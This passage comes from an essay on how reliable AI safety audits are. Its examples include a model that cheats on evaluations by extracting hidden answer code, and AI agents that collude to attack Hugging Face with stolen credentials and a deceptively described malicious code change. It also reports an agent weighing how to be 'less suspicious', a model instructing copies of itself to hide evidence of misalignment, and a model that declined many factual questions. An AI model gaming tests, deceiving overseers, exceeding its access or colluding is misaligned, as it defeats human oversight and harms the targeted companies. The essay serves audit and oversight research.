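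A commentary on that study, *The Failure of Blobology*, argues that the yes-or-no format caused some of the disagreement. This seems right, because the teams' results agreed much better when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the underlying brain maps. But people who read audits often want a yes-or-no answer too, for example on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Two auditors with similar evidence could easily reach opposite answers.

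Some questions divide analysts more than others. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12. Again, competence and prior beliefs did not explain the differences. Analysts agreed more in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a technique that uses light to measure brain activity. At least 80% of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset, and they agreed more where earlier research strongly supported the expected answer. AI auditors rarely have much earlier research to go on, so their questions are probably among the more divisive.

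### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

One of METR's measurements shows how much can depend on an auditor's choice of method. METR often summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

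| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test. Excluding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

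The standard method's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and excludes both other estimates. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that the analyst should have scored them differently. If METR had followed its usual practice and published only the first row, readers would have seen a fairly ordinary result and had no reason to suspect that another scoring rule would make it more than 20 times as large.

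METR published all three numbers but endorsed none of them. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be correct, but the outside measurement did little to support it.

Similar choices affected the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues reported that at least 20% of the agents in their collection showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. The report discloses the higher figure in a footnote, but most people who quote the report will probably use the figure in the main text.

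### Treating silence as reassurance

When an audit report does not mention a danger, the auditor may have looked and found nothing, or may never have looked. Readers often fail to distinguish the two. Experimental evidence suggests that people are too trusting when someone withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had one player see a secret number and decide whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, so withholding the number suggested that it was low. When the number was withheld, the guessers did not allow for this enough and on average guessed too high.

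An audit differs from this game because the auditor usually agrees on the scope before making any findings. But the developer may already know where its problems are when it negotiates the scope, so readers should still be a little suspicious when a topic is excluded.

The Hugging Face report had several exclusions that were easy to overlook. The investigators could not assess whether agents had used the same message board to attack other companies, except as a step towards attacking Hugging Face. They described one such step, in which agents took over a computing environment that another company's customer had rented. They also could not investigate whether the research model behind most of the attack might influence OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data. The report leaves open whether the agents made separate attacks on other companies, but someone who remembers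 only that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face could easily assume they did not.

Lack of time created gaps even within the agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but they did not have time to read and use much of the output on three of them: large joint projects, team structures, and ways of evading security checks. For the last, they relied on examples from an earlier search of a much smaller collection. They rightly disclosed this in a methods appendix, but few readers of a 91-page report get that far.

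### Repetition and information cascades

Later accounts can make one finding look like several. After METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, its figures of 11.3 and 270 hours appeared in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and, a month later, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). All three responsibly credited METR and repeated its warning that the numbers were unreliable. But a reader who found these articles and METR's own page would still have only one measurement.

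Caveats can also get lost when people draw further conclusions. Transformer noted that at 11.3 hours the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The article explained why nobody should trust the number, but people can easily repeat the ranking without the explanation.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible people with evidence of their own can end up repeating a mistake. Suppose that a series of experts must each say whether a model is safe. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier experts' verdicts but not their clues. The first expert follows her clue. If the second has the same clue, he agrees with her. A third expert whose clue points the other way has two clues against one, so she does best to ignore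 her own and agree with the others. The fourth expert learns nothing from the third verdict, so he is in the same position, as is everyone after him. They all agree whatever their own clues suggest, so their verdicts add no information.

If the first two clues conflict, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third expert (assuming undecided experts go by their own clue). The group therefore settles on whichever answer first gets a lead of two. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the chance that this answer is wrong is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. Adding more experts doesn't help, but if 25 experts had voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would have been wrong less than 2% of the time. Anderson and Holt tested the idea in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), in which volunteers guessed which of two urns a ball had come from. Cascades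 formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them.

Journalists who repeat an audit usually have no private evidence to suppress, so the theory fits them only loosely. It better fits other experts, such as a biologist who has a weak reason to doubt an auditor's finding but sees that two respected institutes have accepted it. She may reasonably keep quiet, not knowing that one institute simply followed the other.

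Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also pointed out that cascades are fragile, because so little evidence supports them that a small amount of new public information can reverse them. The early story that the Hugging Face agents were trying to steal answers changed in a similar way once outsiders had read the transcripts. But everybody now repeats the investigators' account. Their estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack came from one of the 12 AI searches. It is probably about right, since the message board is consistent with it, but more articles quoting it don't make it more certain.

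### How an independent adviser can weaken other checks

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated why nobody had dealt with the danger earlier, even though the fleet had a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

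Haddon-Cave found that all three had failed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ never clarified its role and endorsed BAE's work without having read BAE's reports. The ministry's team delegated the project to a fairly junior person without enough supervision and accepted the result. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

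The Nimrod's safety case formally involved a manufacturer, an independent adviser and the ministry as customer. But the adviser endorsed the work without reading it, so the endorsement added nothing and may have done harm by giving the ministry a reason not to look more closely. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because many of those involved already assumed that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying, and they might have been just as careless without an adviser.

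METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a careful evaluator could have a similar effect without making Qinetiq's mistakes. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved. METR found this reassuring because a company that caught these incidents would probably also catch more worrying behaviour. It also cited OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a good sign. METR published this assessment on 26 June. The alert about the agents' message board came the next day, and OpenAI's staff then let the test continue.

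METR could judge only the incidents that OpenAI had shared, and most of the agents in the later attack ran on a different model. METR warned that checking whether models were learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems, and that the public should not treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI or in government relaxed because of what METR wrote. But a board member or official who read only that a respected evaluator had found OpenAI's monitoring reassuring would have missed these more important warnings.

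### AI models as readers of the evidence

The Hugging Face investigators relied on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of their evidence, and that model had taken part in the attack. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 100 hours to read two million tokens. The analysis agents often managed other agents, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but wrote that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents.

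This applied even to the test of whether the transcript collection was complete. The investigators told an analysis agent to search the transcripts for the author of each of the 100 sampled messages. If the agent had reported false matches, the collection would have looked more complete than it was.

The investigators documented several errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some useful examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up. In a search for agents that had considered warning a human, only three to six of the ten results were genuine.

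In the most revealing error, an analysis agent did not make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. That agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless description. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board and might, for all it knew, have had the owner's approval too. In a separate case, an agent in the attack had reasoned that one method would be "less suspicious" than another. An analysis agent played this down because the context concerned an automatic filter, not a person.

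Wijk and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. They worried that this had made their picture of the agents' reasoning too charitable, or had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. This problem affects some findings much more than others. A transcript in which a command returns the wrong output is fairly clear evidence of tampering, whoever points it out. The finding that agents rarely tried to evade detection by people is weaker, because it depends on a model noticing deception and describing it as such. The investigators acknowledged that stronger examples might exist.

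False alarms are easier to catch than misses, because a person can read a passage that the model has flagged and reject it. The investigators mostly read passages that the analysis agents had selected, so they were unlikely to come across anything important that an agent had missed.

The investigators also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and they suspected that reading transcripts full of such cooperation might make it more likely to do the same. The incidents OpenAI described to METR in June included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies in the analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them.

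Their defence of using AI at all is convincing. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no group of people could have read the material in six days. Without the analysis agents, they could have studied only a small fraction of it and might never have understood how hundreds of agents had organised themselves.

### Shared errors and favouritism between models

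A second model reading the same evidence may miss the first model's mistakes, because research suggests that different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the largest and most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for auditors, who would most want to use those models.

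In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. They measured similarity by how often two models made the same mistakes, adjusting for chance and each model's accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

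Some of this apparent favouritism is justified, because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Better models were generally better judges. But when a strong model had answered incorrectly, it was more likely than a weaker model to prefer its own answer. Having the model reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

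All three studies used questions far shorter and simpler than the Hugging Face transcripts, so we can't estimate from their figures how much favouritism affected that investigation. Most of the attackers ran on another OpenAI model, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have been charitable to them because they were similar models, or because it tends to accept whatever point of view it is reading. Having a model from a different developer read the same transcripts would help to settle this.

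### Ways to check an AI reader

Using another developer's model would probably help most with deliberate deception, since a model from Anthropic or Google has less obvious reason to protect OpenAI's agents. It would help less with ordinary mistakes, because the best models share many errors. OpenAI would also not want to send its model's private reasoning to a competitor's servers. Running an openly downloadable model on its own computers would avoid this, but that model might be worse at interpreting the reasoning.

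Auditors can also plant test cases by writing or altering some transcripts to contain known misbehaviour, mixing them with the real ones, and counting how many the model finds. If it found 40 out of 50, the auditors could estimate that it was missing about a fifth of similar cases. The test works only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and it can't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. A model might also recognise the test and read more carefully than usual. This is a real concern because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about whether and how it was being evaluated.

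The investigators used a similar method to check their reconstruction of when events happened. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so they estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test the estimates, they hid known times one by one and predicted them. Across about 139,000 predictions, half were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the known times tended to be clustered together, so the test was weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without a clock. They therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates for those were within a few minutes. This was a good check, done in very little time. They could not check the model's judgements about deception in the same way, because they had no list of correct answers.

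For those judgements, the best check is for people to read some randomly chosen evidence themselves before they see the model's summary. Wijk and colleagues read some random excerpts, but the analysis agents had suggested most of what they read. Random reading is good at catching common problems but not rare ones. If people read 100 random excerpts and find no deception, they can be fairly confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3% of excerpts. But if only three of 1,300 transcripts contained a serious plot, even people who managed to read 100 complete transcripts at random would have about a four in five chance of missing all three. Auditors who care about rare events therefore need AI to search for them, and can use random reading only to check whether the AI is generally trustworthy.

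### The case for a single investigator

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to use only one investigator, even for an important audit. Few people are qualified for this work. If two groups had investigated the Hugging Face attack at the same time, each might have had fewer experts, and both would have needed time from the same OpenAI researchers during an unusually busy period.

A single author is also easier to hold responsible. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case, and none of them made sure the work was done properly. Haddon-Cave, by contrast, was the sole author of his review. He criticised individuals by name and put his own name to the conclusions, so he was clearly responsible for any errors.

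Speed matters too. The red-card project took 20 months to answer one question about soccer. Wijk and colleagues submitted their first draft three days after they started and published their report within a month, while OpenAI was still training models that might behave the same way. Other developers could act on an imperfect report in August, whereas a much better one in 2028 would probably describe models nobody used any more.

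The last reason is security, since each additional team could leak information. METR argues that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence. A developer that had to share them with five groups would probably share less with each.

These are strong reasons to have one team collect sensitive evidence and report on it quickly, but weaker reasons to rely on one method of analysis. A single team can calculate its main results under several reasonable assumptions and publish them all, as METR did with the time horizons. This takes little extra time and gives nobody else access to the developer's secrets. It shows readers which conclusions depend on a choice that another competent analyst might have made differently, though it won't reveal a mistake that runs through all of the team's work.

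## How much does a second independent audit add?

A second auditor may catch mistakes that the first can't see in its own work. The benefit depends mainly on how often the two auditors miss the same flaws and whether readers see both reports.

### The arithmetic of two audits

Suppose that each auditor misses a serious flaw with probability m. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss it with probability m². But auditors often share methods, tools and limits on access, so a flaw that escapes one is more likely to escape the other. The general formula for the chance that both miss is:

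m² + r·m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two auditors' misses. At r = 0, the formula gives m², the result for independent auditors. At r = 1, it gives m, because two auditors who always miss the same flaws are no better than one.

In an invented example, 20% of AI systems have a serious flaw, and an auditor misses 30% of these flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound systems. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. One auditor gives a clean report to 60 of the flawed systems and 720 of the sound ones, so a system with a clean report still has a 60 in 780 chance of being flawed, or 7.7%. The table extends this to two auditors, and the correlation in its fourth row applies to both misses and false alarms.

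| What the reader has | Flawed systems that get this far (of 200) | Sound systems that get this far (of 800) | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One clean report | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Two clean reports, independent auditors | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| Two clean reports, correlation 0.5 | 39 | 684 | 5.4% |
| One clean report, chosen by the developer from two independent audits | 102 | 792 | 11.4% |

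A second clean report cuts the remaining risk of a flaw by almost two-thirds if the two auditors are independent, but by less than a third if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If the first auditor has missed a flaw, an independent second auditor would catch it 70% of the time, and a correlated one 35% of the time.

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated the errors of frontier AI auditors are. The correlation is probably well above zero, since auditors tend to get similar access from the same few companies and increasingly use AI models that share many errors. A reader who treats two clean reports as independent will usually be too confident.

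### False alarms and split verdicts

A second audit also increases the share of sound systems that fail, from 10% to 19% if the auditors are independent and either can fail a system. In the example, 42 more flawed systems fail, but so do 72 more sound ones. A correlation of 0.5 between the auditors' errors halves both increases, to 21 and 36.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens after a failed audit. If the developer only has to do two more weeks of testing, catching 42 serious flaws is worth 72 false alarms. If it has to cancel the release, it will contest every failure and probably stop hiring strict auditors. If a system instead fails only when both auditors fail it, independent auditors produce just 8 false alarms but let 102 flawed systems through.

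In this example, if one auditor raises an alarm and the other reports no flaw, the chance of a flaw is 37%, up from 20% before the audits. The reports don't cancel out because auditors here miss flaws more often than they report ones that don't exist, which makes an alarm stronger evidence than a clean report. An auditor that raised too many false alarms would deserve less weight, but disagreement should usually lead to further investigation.

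### When the developer publishes only the favourable report

The last row of the table describes a developer that commissions two audits and publishes a clean report if it gets one. If the system is flawed, the chance that at least one auditor misses the flaw is 51%. If the system is sound, the chance of at least one clean report is 99%. After a clean published report, the chance of a flaw is therefore 11.4%, compared with 7.7% after a single clean audit that the developer had to publish whatever the result. The public learns less than it would have from that single audit, even though the developer learns more. If the developer commissions five audits and publishes one clean report, the chance of a flaw is about 17%, so readers learn almost nothing from the report.

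The public can still be misled when both auditors are honest, competent and free of financial ties to the developer. Readers would also need to know how many audits the developer had commissioned, which they can't learn from a clean report.

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some evidence that this happens. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 published audits. Most of the tools in those audits passed a rule of thumb that federal regulators use to spot possible discrimination. But other research suggested that many such tools would fail, so *Null Compliance* (2024) infers that employers were more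 likely to publish favourable audits than unfavourable ones. An unfavourable audit could invite a discrimination lawsuit, and a company's lawyers might consider it safer to break the publication rule.

This is an inference, since nobody outside the companies has seen the missing audits. Some employers may not use these tools, or may use them in ways the law doesn't cover, since it applies only when a tool largely decides the outcome or outweighs every other criterion. Still, the employers had a clear motive, and the average of the published audits is a poor guide to the tools that New York employers use.

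Frontier AI developers have similar opportunities when a contract lets them block publication. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is rarely clear from public information whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. They want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public notice at the start of every audit would also help, because readers could then ask about audits whose results were never published.

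### Four teams and one hidden objective

How often auditors miss flaws is hard to measure because usually nobody knows which flaws exist. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a flaw. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were mistaken. The model did not reveal this objective when asked. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate the model.

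Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included searching the training data, provoking the model to behave in revealing ways, and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, roughly as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

A result from four teams is weak statistical evidence about access. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the restricted team. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. But a straightforward reason to think access mattered is that the other teams could find traces of the objective in material the restricted team couldn't open.

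This suggests that a second team with the same restricted access would add little, because it would mostly miss the same things as the first. It would probably be better to give one team more access, or to give the second team a kind of evidence that the first lacked. The success of all three better-equipped teams also suggests that a second audit adds less when the first is already very good, although a real auditor can't be sure there is something to find and may give up sooner.

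### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the tests could run, and both published their results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

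Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped users with plainly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs, when the instructions to the model encouraged this. A simple, direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was also too ready to flatter or agree with users. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions over a user's, but were easier to talk out of their safeguards than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

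Little of this surprised the companies. OpenAI wrote that the areas where Anthropic saw room for improvement generally matched its own research priorities, but it credited Anthropic with testing some areas that OpenAI had paid less attention to, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Confirmation by a competitor is still useful to the public, which otherwise had only OpenAI's own account of how its models behaved.

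The tests also show how an unfamiliar auditor can introduce new errors. Anthropic ran some of them in a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused software tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it was incompatible with Anthropic's software. One test measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own setup, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Someone who relied on the scores alone would have underestimated what OpenAI's models could do.

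Tests designed for one company's models can also be worse at finding problems in another's. For one set of tests, OpenAI had asked people to find conversations that made particular models fail, then replayed those conversations to other models. Claude did better than OpenAI's models, which OpenAI partly expected because its testers had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Anthropic had built some of its scenarios around Claude's known problems, which would tend to make OpenAI's models look better. A good result on a test designed for another model is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on a test designed for the model being audited.

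Anthropic's results even depended on which of its own tools it used. It had one AI agent work through 250 suggested scenarios and another choose what to investigate. On many of the earlier tests, o3 had looked as good as the Claude models or better, but it showed no such advantage when the second agent tried to elicit harmful answers. Anthropic could learn this on its own, so a single auditor can get some of the benefit of a second audit by using two methods.

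Neither company was an ordinary independent auditor. Each had a reason to find fault with the other because they compete for customers, but also a reason to be polite because the other was testing it at the same time. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because of the logistical effort, and suggested that publishing the tests for anyone to use would be easier to scale up. But if every auditor used the same published tests, they would be more likely to miss the same problems.

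### The New York State Comptroller's re-check

Most second audits of AI will probably be much more modest than the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the hiring law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, simply read the same documents again and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

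Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. The Comptroller's staff needed no special access to find them. The city could have used its formal workbook for such reviews and consulted its own technology office, but it did neither. A competent reviewer with a checklist could apparently have found much of what the city missed.

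The Comptroller also tested the city's complaint system by calling its public hotline. Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so it was unlikely to learn about the problems it had missed in the documents.

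Some of the 17 potential problems may be false alarms. The city could have found out which were real by investigating them. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations, saying that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The public therefore has two official reviews of the same 32 companies with very different results, and no ruling on which was right. The Comptroller's work may well lead to better reviews, but it didn't establish how many of these employers had broken the law.

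### Errors in benchmarks that experts had already checked

Auditors often rely on scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring what AI models can do. Several groups have rechecked the benchmarks and found far more errors than the original checks had suggested.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experienced engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, then kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

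One common fault was that tests required details the problem description never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so a model could repair the software correctly and still fail by using a different name. Other tests checked for extra features that were not in the description.

OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would be 16% of the benchmark's 500. The original three reviews of each problem evidently missed many faults.

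More reviewers may have helped, but the second review also had evidence that didn't exist in 2024. Strong models had since attempted every problem many times, so the reviewers could focus on the problems the models repeatedly failed. OpenAI also found that the leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 could reproduce one of the official fixes exactly. OpenAI had to test the models to discover this, because no number of experts could have found it by rereading the problems.

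FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a similar history. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* later raised this to a cautious 10%, although Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released the corrected version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

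Epoch checked its own work both times, so a new outside auditor can't explain the improvement. The second time, it had an AI system that could work through problems that take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI also reviewed its own benchmark. Both organisations found their earlier mistakes when they had a new method, which is some evidence that a different method matters more than a different organisation. Outside auditors may still be needed, because Epoch and OpenAI were willing to publish embarrassing results about their own products, and an auditor can't count on every developer to do that.

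Second checks can also disagree with each other. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields, *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reported an error rate of about 30%. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Part of the difference may come from how many reviewers must object before an answer counts as wrong, an issue Scale AI raised in its reply. If one objection is enough, reviewers will catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. The same tradeoff arises when either of two auditors can fail a system.

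A later review of the whole exam was more careful. Experts and AI models confirmed 668 questions as correct. When a question was wrong but repairable, two experts worked on it independently and another expert settled the result, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. This procedure is slow and expensive, but it provides a way to resolve disagreements.

### Joint audits of company accounts

Financial regulators have much longer experience with two auditors. In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine the same company and sign one opinion. France has required this of listed companies since 1966. According to *Joint Audit*, a summary by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), Denmark required joint audits from 1930 until 2005, when it dropped the rule because of what a Danish law had called an "unnecessary financial burden on companies". By 2015, none of Denmark's 100 largest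 listed companies still used two auditors.

Researchers can't directly see whether an audit missed something, so they look for signs in the accounts. A common one is unusually large accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates rather than cash received or paid. Managers can use these estimates to make profits look better, and a good auditor should object. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* compares large French companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe from 2009 to 2016 and finds no difference in accruals. French companies may even have been more likely to report profits just above a target, which can suggest that someone adjusted the figures to reach it.

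The Danish results are no more encouraging. Among listed non-financial companies between 2002 and 2010, those with joint audits paid higher fees, but their accruals were not significantly different. Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues reviewed the existing research in *Joint Audit* (2013) and found limited support for the claim that joint audits improve quality.

The evidence from Sweden is more favourable, but harder to interpret because companies there chose whether to hire a second auditor. In *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (2012), Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues found that Swedish companies with two auditors had smaller abnormal accruals and better credit ratings than those with one. But a well-run company might pay for a second auditor to reassure its lenders, and its accounts would probably have been good anyway. The researchers could adjust only for the differences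 they could measure. The French and Danish studies are less exposed to this problem because the law determined whether most companies had a second auditor, although France differs from its neighbours in other ways too.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is free-riding. Both firms sign the same opinion, so each benefits from the other's work but pays only for its own. A firm may check less because it expects its partner to catch mistakes. Deng, Lu and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014) and found that pairing a large firm with a small one could produce weaker evidence than hiring the large firm alone.

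A second audit can add no protection if having a partner makes each auditor less careful. In the invented example, one careful auditor misses 30% of flaws. If each auditor misses 55% when working with a partner, the two together also miss about 30%, even if their misses are independent.

Rules on sharing the work might reduce free-riding. H2A, the French audit regulator, points out in *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* that the Danish law had no specific rule on how the two auditors should divide the work. H2A has an interest in defending the French system, but its criticism of the Danish one seems fair. The lack of a rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because French standards require a balanced division and a review of the partner's work, and the comparison with other European companies still found no gain in quality.

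Joint audits are also a poor test of what a separate second audit would achieve, because the two firms usually divide the company between them, and each part gets one full examination and a lighter review. Accruals are a crude measure too. A joint audit that prevented one huge fraud every ten years could be worth its cost without visibly affecting the average company's accruals.

Governments have also wanted joint audits for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues describe a British proposal to require them at the largest listed companies, partly to increase competition among accounting firms. In 2010 the European Commission suggested, but did not require, pairing one of the four dominant firms with a smaller one so that smaller firms could gain experience with large clients. AI auditing has a similar shortage of experienced firms, and a new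 evaluator could learn a lot by working with METR. That would be a reasonable use of money, but the benefit would come mostly in later audits. It would also pair a strong auditor with a weaker one, the case in which Deng and colleagues found free-riding to be a danger.

### Repetition, re-checks, parallel teams and working papers

A second auditor need not repeat everything. The main choices differ greatly in cost and in the mistakes they can reveal.

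| Type of second check | Extra cost | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repetition: another auditor does the whole audit again | About the same as the first audit | Mistakes in gathering evidence, testing and judgement | Flaws that both auditors' methods or access conceal |
| Partial re-check: someone repeats a sample of the tests | Roughly in proportion to the sample, plus the cost of setting up | Invented results and habitual carelessness | Rare mistakes outside the sample |
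| Parallel teams: several groups work at the same time without seeing one another's results | One more audit for each extra team, or less if they share evidence | Conclusions that depend on one team's choices | Gaps in any evidence they share |
| Review of working papers: someone reads the auditor's notes, data and reasoning | A small fraction of an audit | Skipped steps, weak arguments and overstated conclusions | False evidence, and tests that nobody ran |

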